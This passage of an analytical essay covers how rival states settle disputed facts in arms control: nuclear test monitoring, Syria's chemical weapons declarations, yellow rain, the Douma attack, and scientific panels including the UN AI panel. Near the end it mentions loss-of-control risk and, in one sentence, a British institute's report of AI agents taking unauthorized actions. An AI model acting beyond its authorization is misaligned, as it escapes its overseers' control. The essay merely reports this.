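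The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still needs ratification by nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required for it to enter into force, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, Russia has signed but withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The monitoring network operates anyway, because the signatories fund it provisionally. When the United States accuses Russia or China of testing, both sides can therefore see the seismic data, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, and both sides have helped to prevent that by withholding or withdrawing ratification. The United States said in 2025 that it was not pursuing ratification.

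If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, Washington could have asked Beijing for an explanation and then requested an inspection, which would have needed approval from the treaty's executive council. The inspectors would still have had trouble knowing where to look, because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometers, with no two points more than 50 km apart, and the organization's coordinates for the two events are 59 km apart.

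Inspectors would also have had to arrive quickly. One of the best signs of an underground nuclear explosion is argon-37, a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons strike calcium in the rock. Half of it decays every 35 days, and more than 60 such periods have passed since June 2020. If there was a test, longer-lived traces would remain underground, but inspectors would have to drill almost exactly into the cavity to find them.

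Governments can open their test sites without the treaty. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and the Russian site on Novaya Zemlya. They also want the five recognized nuclear powers to define a nuclear test, because the treaty does not. According to Liang, all the negotiating parties shared the American reading that any self-sustaining chain reaction breaks the ban. The definition matters for experiments with yields of a few kilograms, because China could in theory deny in good faith that these were tests, which it could not do for a yield of several hundred tons.

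The precedents for access are discouraging. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other four powers to Nevada, and that China and Russia declined. Yeaw told the Geneva conference that China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site. As with Iraq in the 1990s, these refusals prove little. China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and has always relied on secrecy to protect it, so it might well have refused even if it had nothing to hide.

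Private scientists would find it harder to step in now than they did in 1986. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been detained in China on spying charges since November 2024, according to supporters and a US senator cited in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026).

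## Chemical weapons: disputed declarations and disputed attacks

Disputes over chemical weapons raise three questions that call for different evidence: what a state holds, whether an attack took place, and who carried it out. Inspectors judge a state's holdings from its records, its factories and what its scientists remember. To establish that an attack took place, they rely on blood and soil samples and survivors' accounts. To name the attacker, they also need evidence of who was responsible, such as flight records or munition fragments. Answering one question can leave the others open. Traces of chlorine in a bedroom do not show whose aircraft dropped the cylinder, and a government can hide a stock of nerve agent without having carried out a particular attack.

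The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare and destroy all their chemical weapons. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, so it covers even chlorine, which waterworks use routinely. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance, starting from each member's baseline declaration.

### What the Soviet declaration left out

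The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their chemical stockpiles before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. Their foreign ministers agreed to the exchange at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in September 1989, and it took place that December. The Soviet Union declared about 40,000 tons of agent and the United States about 30,000. Some Western estimates of the Soviet stockpile had been several times higher, and many American officials doubted the Soviet declaration.

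Later evidence suggests the total was about right. Russia declared roughly the same amount when it joined the convention, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of the last of it in September 2017, and nobody has reported finding a large hidden stock. But the declaration left out a line of research. In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the program, and a colleague revealed that Soviet institutes had developed a new family of nerve agents, now called Novichok. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov for disclosing state secrets, which is hard to reconcile with Russia's later position that no such program existed. In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility.

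A few kilograms of a new agent make no visible difference to a total of 40,000 tons, and watching a state burn its declared stockpile does not show inspectors what the state left off its list. In this case, an insider exposed the omission.

### How inspectors test a declaration

Syria's declaration received far closer scrutiny. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed more than a thousand people, by most estimates, in Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad, who denied responsibility. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria accepted a Russian-American plan and joined the convention. The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* describes how the government handed over documents in stages and submitted its formal declaration on 23 October, with help from OPCW experts. It listed about 1,300 tons of chemicals,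 a third more than outsiders had assumed. In 2014, ships carried the chemicals abroad to be destroyed.

The OPCW soon noticed gaps in the declaration, and in April 2014 it created a Declaration Assessment Team to investigate them. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*, an overview of the work up to the team's 25th visit, lists more than 150 technical meetings, 70 interviews with people from the program, 160 samples and 100 documents. The team compared these sources with one another and with the declaration.

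Documents let inspectors draw up a material balance, which works like a company's accounts:

undeclared stock = produced + imported − used − destroyed − declared

Suppose a state's records show that it produced 1,500 tons and imported nothing. It says it used 200 tons in tests before joining the convention and declares the other 1,300, so the account balances. But if the production figure could be off by 10 percent and the test figure by half, as much as 250 tons could be missing, enough to fill several hundred large aerial bombs. The account is only as reliable as its least certain entry, which for Syria was the amount used or destroyed before 2013. The team was never able to verify that amount.

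Inspectors can use samples to check a declaration without relying on paperwork. Sarin breaks down quickly in damp soil, but it leaves behind a compound that hardly anything else produces, which then decays into a more durable compound that several nerve agents share. A swab from an empty workshop can therefore reveal an agent that the state never declared, even years later. It cannot show how much of the agent there was, and it gives little indication of when it was there. Interviews help with both, especially if inspectors question people separately and compare their accounts.

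The OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (July 2016) reported that Syria had originally declared four chemical agents and had added a fifth after questions from the team. Samples pointed to five more. Syria then admitted to research on one of those but did not adequately explain the signs of the other four. Most of the samples contained unexpected or undeclared compounds. The OPCW judged many of Syria's explanations scientifically or technically implausible, and some of Syria's new answers contradicted its earlier ones.

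In the same report, the inspectors credited Syria with staying in contact and correcting parts of its declaration. But such corrections may come from officials who are honestly reconstructing forty years of badly kept records, or from officials who admit only what inspectors have already found. The inspectors could have told which with original documents and access to the program's leaders, but they had neither. They wrote that more consultations were unlikely to bring concrete results unless Syria changed its approach.

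The prediction held for eight years. One dispute concerned a site that Syria said had never produced chemical weapons. The OPCW had concluded from all the evidence, including samples, that "production and/or weaponisation" of nerve agents had taken place there, according to al-bab (2020), a website run by the British journalist Brian Whitaker. By 2021 Syria had amended its declaration 17 times, and 20 issues were still open, according to al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). In 2024 the United Nations reported that 17 of the 24 issues the team had raised were still open. That November, the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session of the Conference* (2024) reported 20 amendments and 26 issues, 19 of them unresolved. Two of these concerned possible full-scale production at sites where, according to Syria, there should have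 been no activity.

By then, attacks had provided a different kind of evidence. In 2020 OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice in March 2017 near the town of Ltamenah, three years after the declared stock was destroyed. As al-bab (2025) points out, the government had either kept some sarin or made more. The OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used in the Ltamenah attacks and everything else it still had, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the member states suspended some of its rights under the convention.

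Like Syria, Iraq in the 1990s kept changing its account and told inspectors that it had destroyed weapons without keeping proper records. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its chemical stock in 1991. Missing records and changing stories are therefore poor evidence of hidden weapons on their own, since Iraq had few or no weapons left while Syria did have some. The samples and, after 2017, the sarin attacks distinguished Syria's case from Iraq's.

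### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back and promised to cooperate. But it told the OPCW that it did not know which parts of the program its predecessor had left undeclared, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). It handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents in January 2026, and the total had reached about 100,000 documents by October, according to Jeles's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (2026). The OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026) reports that former experts from the program gave inspectors more information supporting the OPCW's earlier view that Assad's government had not declared the whole program.

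In early May 2026 an OPCW team began visiting suspect sites along the northern coast and in central Syria. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) states that the team found "dozens of undeclared chemical munitions", including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Reuters that searchers had found more than 70 rockets and bombs. In June the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that some of the rockets were of the type used in Ghouta in 2013.

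That month Syria amended its declaration to add another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions, and two storage sites to hold the finds. In July the Executive Council approved the arrangements for storage and destruction and restored Syria's rights. In August inspectors checked the stored items against the new declaration and watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions whose destruction they had verified in Syria since 2014. The bombs belonged to category three, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment (Al-Monitor, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons*, 2026). *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in November a team found more equipment that it believed was linked to making or using chemical weapons.

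The finds confirm that Assad's declaration was incomplete, which his government's 20 amendments had already shown. They also make an innocent explanation for the remaining gaps much less likely, because officials are unlikely to have forgotten bombs and a production facility. But empty bombs do not show how much agent the government kept, and 19 issues were still open in September, no fewer than under Assad.

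Nobody knows how much is left to find in Syria. The OPCW had information on more than 100 suspect locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared. By late May its teams had visited more than 20 sites, and it was still investigating whether Syria should have declared at least four of them. If those four and no others prove declarable, and if the 20 were a random sample of the 100, about 20 of the suspect sites would be declarable, with a 95 percent range from 6 to 44. Inspectors went to high-priority places first, so the true number is probably toward the lower end of that range. Some evidence has also disappeared. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, to keep their contents out of the hands of radicals, and 75 undeclared cylinders went missing from a location near Aleppo. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Katoub did not expect a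 fully accurate declaration.

Russia, which had backed Assad, does not accept the conclusion that most other governments have drawn. In June its delegate urged them to "cool their ardour", according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. At the September meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Russia argued that armed groups had held much of Syria during the war, that the Islamic State had made and used chemical weapons, and that nobody had published verifiable proof of who owned the new finds. In a letter to the OPCW, Russia accused Britain, one of the countries helping Syria with the search, of planning to destroy evidence of Western involvement and fabricate evidence against Russia.

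This is partly true. The OPCW found that the Islamic State had fired mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, at the town of Marea in 2015. The new Syrian government fought Assad and gains from every discovery that discredits him, so its word alone would not be enough. But the Islamic State fired its mustard from artillery, while the 42 destroyed munitions were bombs made for aircraft, which only the Syrian and allied air forces flew. Inspectors had also been asking about missing munitions for years before the present government had any influence over the evidence. Anyone who planted the bombs would have had to make them match boxes of documents and the separate accounts of former staff. Russia itself told the Security Council that it was pleased with the Executive Council's July decision to restore Syria's rights, which came after Syria had declared the finds.

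This dispute ended only because the old government lost a war and the new one was willing to open the stores to inspectors. Better instruments were not the reason, since the inspectors had already reached much the same conclusion in 2016 from samples and contradictory answers.

### Yellow rain

Sometimes the parties dispute whether a chemical attack happened at all. From the late 1970s, Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, described aircraft releasing a yellow substance over their villages. They said that people who touched or inhaled it vomited and bled, and that many died. Similar reports came from Cambodia and Afghanistan.

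On 13 September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons use in Southeast Asia. A laboratory had found unusually high levels of trichothecenes, poisons that certain molds produce, on a leaf and stem from Cambodia. Washington accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to its allies in Laos and Vietnam and of using them in Afghanistan. In March 1982 Haig sent Congress a report that put the number of deaths at more than 10,000. If the accusations were true, Moscow had broken both the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons, and the 1972 convention that bans the possession of toxin weapons.

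The laboratory evidence came mostly from Chester Mirocha, a specialist in plant disease at the University of Minnesota, who found the toxins in several samples, including blood and urine from people who reported attacks. A chemist at Rutgers University found them in a sample that ABC News had obtained. But the US Army's own chemical laboratory tested dozens of samples without finding any, and British government scientists found none either. If one sample in twenty contained the toxins, the chance that sixty in a row would test clean would be 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. Defenders of the charge could reply that the toxins decay in heat and that some methods miss low concentrations. However, Canadian scientists found traces in the blood of people in the region who had reported no attack, which suggests that moldy food was one source.

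British scientists had meanwhile noticed that the yellow spots were full of pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to carry the toxin into the lungs. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and colleagues proposed in 1983 that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. Bees digest the protein inside pollen grains and excrete the empty shells, and the grains in the samples were empty. The pollen came from local plants that bees visit, and the mixture varied from spot to spot, as expected from many bees but not from a factory. In 1984 Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley went to Thailand, where a swarm flying too high for them to notice showered them with yellow droppings. Chinese scientists had investigated a yellow rain in Jiangsu province in 1976 and reached the same conclusion.

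Moscow also chose a theory that blamed its rival, though a much worse one. It told the United Nations that American herbicides had allowed a grass to spread across Vietnam, and that the wind had carried a toxic mold from this grass to the refugees' villages.

The United Nations sent experts to investigate the allegations, but the governments of Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan kept them out, so the experts had to rely on interviews with refugees in Thailand and Pakistan, often months after the alleged attacks, and on samples that had passed through many hands. In late 1982 they reported that they could not consider the allegations proven, but could not dismiss the circumstantial evidence that someone had used a toxic chemical in some cases.

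An American team that worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1985 did little better. Many of the refugees it questioned turned out to be repeating what others had told them. Meselson's group also showed refugees leaves spotted with bee droppings, and many said the spots were the poison.

The bee explanation accounts well for the yellow spots, and most scientists accept it, but it doesn't rule out attacks on the Hmong. Soldiers may have used tear gas or some other chemical during the fighting, and frightened people who fell ill afterward from disease or bad food could have blamed the yellow spots on leaves. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified American records in 2007 and judged that the evidence strongly supported the use of chemical or biological weapons, though they thought a definitive judgment impossible. Because much of their material consists of refugee interviews and intelligence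 reports, it is better evidence of some kind of attack than of a Soviet mold toxin.

The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. It had publicly accused the Soviet Union before a second laboratory confirmed the result, and retreating would have damaged its credibility on other charges of Soviet cheating. No outsider reached a site in time to collect fresh samples, so better data cannot disprove the charge to those who still believe it. The OPCW can at least prevent a repeat of the argument between laboratories. It has designated 33 laboratories to test environmental samples, and it sends the same material to two of them, which work separately.

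### Whether there was an attack on Douma

Much better laboratory work did not prevent a dispute over Douma, the last rebel-held town in eastern Ghouta. On 7 April 2018, as government forces closed in, residents reported a gas attack. Videos showed dozens of bodies in an apartment building with a yellow gas cylinder on its roof terrace, and a second cylinder on a bed in another building. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which investigates reported chemical attacks in Syria, did not reach the town until a week later. By then Syrian and Russian forces controlled Douma and residents had buried the dead, so the mission never examined a body.

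The mission's job was to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, not who had used it. Its final report, in March 2019, found no trace of nerve agents. It found chlorinated compounds, including some that form when chlorine reacts with wood, and concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, had been used as a weapon.

Two OPCW inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had measured the cylinders in Douma, compared the damage to them with the damage to the roofs and considered it more likely that someone had placed them by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them. His assessment leaked in May 2019. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped write the first draft of the mission's interim report, complained to his superiors in June 2018 that an edited version overstated the evidence for chlorine. He pointed out that the chlorinated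 compounds were present only in tiny amounts and could have come from other sources, and that toxicologists the OPCW had consulted doubted that chlorine would kill people so quickly, with so much foam at the mouth. The published interim report left out the claim he had objected to, but the final report concluded that chlorine was the likely agent. WikiLeaks published his complaint in November 2019.

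In February 2020, after an inquiry into the leaks, the OPCW replied that Henderson had played only a supporting role and that Whelan had left in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Three outside engineering experts, working separately and with different methods, had found the damage consistent with cylinders falling from a height. The two inspectors answered that the OPCW had pushed aside people who had worked in Syria in favor of some who had not. How much either man contributed has little bearing on whether his calculations were correct, and the OPCW would have been more convincing if it had published Henderson's analysis with a detailed reply. Instead, it argued that the analysis dealt with who was responsible, which was outside the mission's mandate.

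Russia and Syria also argued that Assad had no motive. He was about to win Douma, they said, and did not need a weapon that would bring on Western air strikes, while the rebels had every reason to fake an attack that might save them. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the rebels agreed to leave Douma within a day of the attack, giving the government a quick surrender it may have wanted. Later in April, Russia brought Douma residents to The Hague, where they said there had been no gas.

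Testimony from witnesses who live under one party's control is hard to weigh, and both sides relied on some, so physical evidence matters more. Henderson could have been right about the cylinders without overturning the conclusion. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between a real air attack and a staged one, and agrees with Henderson that the damage is twice as likely if someone placed the cylinders by hand. But the analyst also thinks the rest of the evidence, including the chlorinated wood and the dozens of dead in the building under one of the cylinders, is twenty times as likely after a real attack. The odds are then ten to one in favor of a real attack. A Russian official who thinks the rebels brought the bodies there and coached the witnesses would give that other evidence no weight, and would end at two to one for a staged attack. The two would disagree mainly about whether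 to trust the people in Douma, which more engineering analysis could not settle.

### Who may name the attacker

When the cylinders fell on Douma, no international body had the job of establishing who was responsible. The Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the United Nations ran together, had done that job until a few months earlier. The Security Council had created it unanimously in August 2015. The mechanism blamed the Islamic State for mustard gas attacks, and the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate in October 2017 and twice more in November, and the investigation ended.

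Russia had grounds to criticize the investigators. They had not visited Khan Shaykhun, which armed opposition groups held, and had relied partly on samples collected by others. Russia argued that someone could have set off a bomb on the ground. But it cast its first veto two days before the investigators published their findings, which suggests that their methods were not its only concern. Three days after the attack on Douma, Russia vetoed an American proposal for a new body, and Russia's own proposals failed to win enough votes.

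Western governments then turned to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 its member states voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) sets out the background to this decision. Russia still holds that the decision was unlawful because the convention gives the OPCW no such role and only the Security Council may judge who is to blame. The convention does not mention attribution, so the legal argument is respectable. Supporters answer that the convention lets member states act on violations, and that they can hardly do so without knowing who committed them. A government that rejects the OPCW's authority can dismiss its reports without answering their evidence, as Russia has largely done.

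The new Investigation and Identification Team reported on Douma in January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Dumayr air base and dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 identified people. The team modeled the gas dispersion and simulated the fall of the cylinders. It also examined the claim that the attack had been staged and found no solid evidence for it. Syria had refused to cooperate with the team. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* reported that Damascus had also alleged staging over an earlier attack, in February 2018, while refusing investigators access to the site.

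International inquiries usually apply a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court requires. The team's conclusion on Douma is well supported at the lower standard. Its wider record also weakens the charge that it exists to condemn Assad. It has attributed seven attacks so far, blaming Syrian forces for six and the Islamic State for the one on Marea. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, lists the six.

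The most recent of the seven is a helicopter attack with a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team began that investigation while Assad was in power and finished it a year after his fall. Syria's present government does not contest the findings. In May 2026 it said it had detained 18 people, including former major generals, suspected of involvement in the chemical weapons program. In September it told the Security Council it was preparing the first trial over the use of these weapons.

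Syria's side of the dispute over Douma ended for the same reason as the dispute over the declaration, but Russia has not changed its position. The most useful evidence may still be in Syria's archives. The OPCW has asked the new authorities for logs, daily reports and flight records from military sites. If the records from Dumayr for 7 April 2018 have survived, they could show which helicopters flew that evening and who gave the order.

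## Joint scientific panels

The dispute over the Syrian government's declaration ended because that government fell. Rival governments that both expect to stay in power need another way to settle facts. The usual proposal is a joint scientific panel, in which experts from rival and neutral countries study a disputed question together.

Negotiators find it hard to settle disputed facts themselves, because conceding a fact usually means conceding part of the treaty. An American diplomat who accepted the Soviet formula for seismic signals in 1959 would have weakened the American case for more inspections. Scientists whose findings are not binding can change their minds more easily. They can also spend years testing instruments and keep working when diplomats have nothing to discuss.

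A panel is most useful for agreeing on what a signal means before anyone has to act on one. Once governments accept how strong a piece of evidence an alarm is, a few independent alarms can bring their estimates together, although the panel cannot change how much they distrust each other at the start.

Whether rivals believe a panel depends largely on how they set it up. A broad mandate can push scientists into political decisions, as in 1958, when they in effect chose how large a secret nuclear test might escape notice. Governments trust the members they appoint, but those members may be acting on instructions. A panel that runs its own tests, rather than only reviewing published research, can fill gaps in that research. A unanimous report is persuasive, but members may have agreed on it by leaving out whatever they disputed. A panel needs some link to negotiations or nobody will use its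 work, but if the link is too close, its members will start to bargain.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

The Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 to design a way of monitoring nuclear tests, is the best evidence that a panel can work. According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), two Swedish defense researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded after an expert meeting in July 1973 that occasional meetings would achieve nothing, and they wanted a standing group with a clear political mandate. Sweden took up the idea, and the disarmament conference in Geneva, the main multilateral forum for such treaties, created the group on 22 July 1976.

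The conference asked the group to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and the centers to process it. It did not ask whether such a system would be good enough to justify a treaty. Governments sent their own experts. Twenty-one member states and six invited countries took part in the first four sessions. The Soviet Union missed the first session but soon joined. The chairman was Swedish and the scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, was Norwegian.

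In its first report, in March 1978, the group proposed a network of more than fifty stations. Each would routinely send a few numbers about every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only on request. In a dispute, one government can check another's reading of a faint signal only if it has the recording. But at the time, stations sent their data by telex, at about 80 bits per second. The 3.1 megabytes that participants exchanged each day in 1991 would have taken three and a half days to send at that speed.

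The group developed its design through three worldwide tests, which Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, describe in detail.

| Test | Dates | Scale | Data exchanged | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Basic readings | Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| Second | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Readings and waveforms | The same three and Canberra |
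| Third | January 1995 to early 2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations, with 60 countries taking part by the end | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request | Arlington |

The first test showed that the group still needed to work on equipment and common standards. In the second, the four centers took turns merging their results into a single list of events, which convinced the group that the final system should have only one center. The third test ran like a real monitoring system. The United States paid for the center, which employed about 50 people and cost an estimated $30 million a year. Its reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events, more than 50 a day.

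The move from sharing readings to sharing waveforms depended on politics as well as technology. The Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to move slowly. But in July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, the Soviet ambassador argued that digital recording and better ways of sending waveforms would make the system much more effective. Soviet experts, who had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva for many years, began to travel, and one group visited Norway's seismic center in May 1987.

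### From experiment to treaty

Negotiations on a full test ban began in 1994, and in March of that year members of the group presented the negotiators with the plan for their third test. The treaty's 50 primary seismic stations came largely from that test. The United States later gave the center's software to the treaty organization in Vienna, which used it to start its own data center.

The experts' knowledge also helped resolve a political dispute. Toward the end of 1995, when the negotiators had nearly settled the list of auxiliary seismic stations, China asked for another station, north of Norway, to listen for underwater sound. Russia refused, and other countries did not want to reopen the list of underwater stations. Norwegian scientists instead proposed a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen, which could also record waves that begin as sound in the ocean and pass into the ground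 at the shore. The treaty includes Jan Mayen among its 120 auxiliary stations.

Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four monitoring technologies, largely because of the group's work. Experts on underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air and radioactive debris had shared little before the talks, so they had to work out together what their instruments could achieve while the diplomats negotiated. Negotiators left satellites out, partly because of the cost. Ringdal had been the group's secretary and had reason to think well of it, but the network has since detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

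The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's data center lists events and can screen out those that look natural, but governments kept the final judgement. Even if the two signals near Lop Nur in June 2020 had been strong enough to classify, each member state would still have decided for itself what they were.

### Why it lasted when the 1958 agreement collapsed

The 1958 conference had less than two months, and data from one underground explosion, to judge whether a control system could work. That judgment was its only result and rested on little data, so new data threatened it. Barth describes how the experts, when they met again in 1959, began by arguing about what they were there to discuss.

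The disarmament conference renewed the later group's mandate instead of asking it for a single verdict. The group had a chairman from a neutral country and data its members had collected together. Its purpose was to collect new data, so a surprising result embarrassed nobody. The Soviet seismologist Ivan Pasechnik had tried to discredit the American instruments in 1959. Console's photographs from 1978 and 1986 show him among the group's members, who were then planning to pool data from instruments in dozens of countries. His government and field were the same, so the setting probably contributed to the change in his behavior.

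The group also had an easier task. For much of its life, no government was seriously negotiating a full ban, and a Soviet expert who agreed to exchange readings conceded nothing about inspections. The group worked by consensus, and in 1984 its members unanimously adopted the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament*. The consensus rule probably slowed the work. The group ran its first worldwide test eight years after its founding and did not include waveforms in one until seven years later.

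AI developers will not wait that long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall about 6,500-fold in eight years. Daley sees the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, but calls it an imperfect model because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions. An AI counterpart would need to work in short cycles and revise its methods often. Daley suggests it could begin with parallel national tests or unofficial ones.

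### The chemical weapons board

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board has a narrower role and no equivalent of the seismologists' worldwide tests. The director-general appoints its 25 members from candidates governments nominate, but they serve as individuals. The board reviews developments in chemistry and advises the director-general, who passes its advice to the member states.

The board's handling of the Novichok nerve agents shows how much a reviewing panel depends on what others disclose. Vil Mirzayanov, who helped expose the Soviet program, published the structures of several of these agents in a 2008 book. In 2013 the board nevertheless reported that it had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed or what their properties were, and governments that knew more had not shared what they knew.

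After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, the director-general asked the board for advice on new types of nerve agent. In November 2019 the member states agreed by consensus to add Novichok agents to the convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. Russia joined the consensus while still denying that it had poisoned the Skripals, so states could agree that a chemical was dangerous without agreeing on who had used it.

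### The United Nations panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. According to the UN, the panel fulfills a promise in the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024. The secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. No country may have more than two members, and the panel has two Americans and two Chinese.

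In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia and many American allies voted in favor. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, which fits the Trump administration's wider opposition to global governance of AI. The country with the most advanced models therefore opposed the panel before it had published anything, which weakens the panel's ability to settle factual disputes between Washington and Beijing. But the American government objects to the UN's role, and that objection could apply regardless of the quality of the panel's reports.

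In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the new panel with the UN's climate and biodiversity panels. In those bodies, governments help define questions, review drafts and approve summaries. This takes years, and the climate panel's full cycle lasts six or seven. The AI panel reports every year, and governments have no such role. Developing countries wanted a modest channel for government guidance, but richer countries strongly opposed any opening for political influence.

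Approving climate summaries is slow, but a government that has approved one finds it awkward to reject the science later. A panel that reports annually can keep closer to the pace of AI, though no government has committed itself to the panel's findings. The founding resolution also left the panel's working rules vague because governments could not agree on them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements, published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July. The report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to child safety, so weapons and loss of control share space with subjects such as schools and farming. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that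 more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel also warned that evidence clear enough to guide governments may come too late for them to act on it.

Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) led with the finding that two countries hold roughly 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems. Most of the governments that backed the panel would therefore have little to declare under a compute treaty. In China, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) stressed that members from all five UN regional groups wrote it together. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (UN, 2026).

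Critics have focused on the panel's independence. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. In September Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. A government that dislikes a finding can use such links to dismiss it, even though they do not show that the finding is wrong. Banning everyone with industry links would exclude many of the people who understand the models best, so full disclosure of funding is more practical.

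### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park mandated the report series. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, so the governments' representatives could comment on findings but not block them. China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to do so after supporting the first.

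The report makes no specific policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments with opposing policies to support it. Where experts disagree, it describes the range of views. It judges that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, and notes that experts differ widely on how likely one is in the future. It reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, but does not conclude whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. Nor does it predict whether progress by 2030 will slow, continue or speed up.

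This is an honest account of a divided field, but a treaty negotiator would also need to know whether the experts disagree because they have different data, interpret the same data differently or accept different levels of risk. A panel could find out by asking each member for a probability and for the test result that would change it. The report also goes out of date quickly. The February edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and six months before the British institute reported its agents' unauthorized actions. The team has published shorter updates between editions, though these also depend on what other people have tested.

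This report and the UN panel's draw on much of the same research, and one scientist helps to lead both. A government that cites them as separate confirmations should also allow for that overlap.

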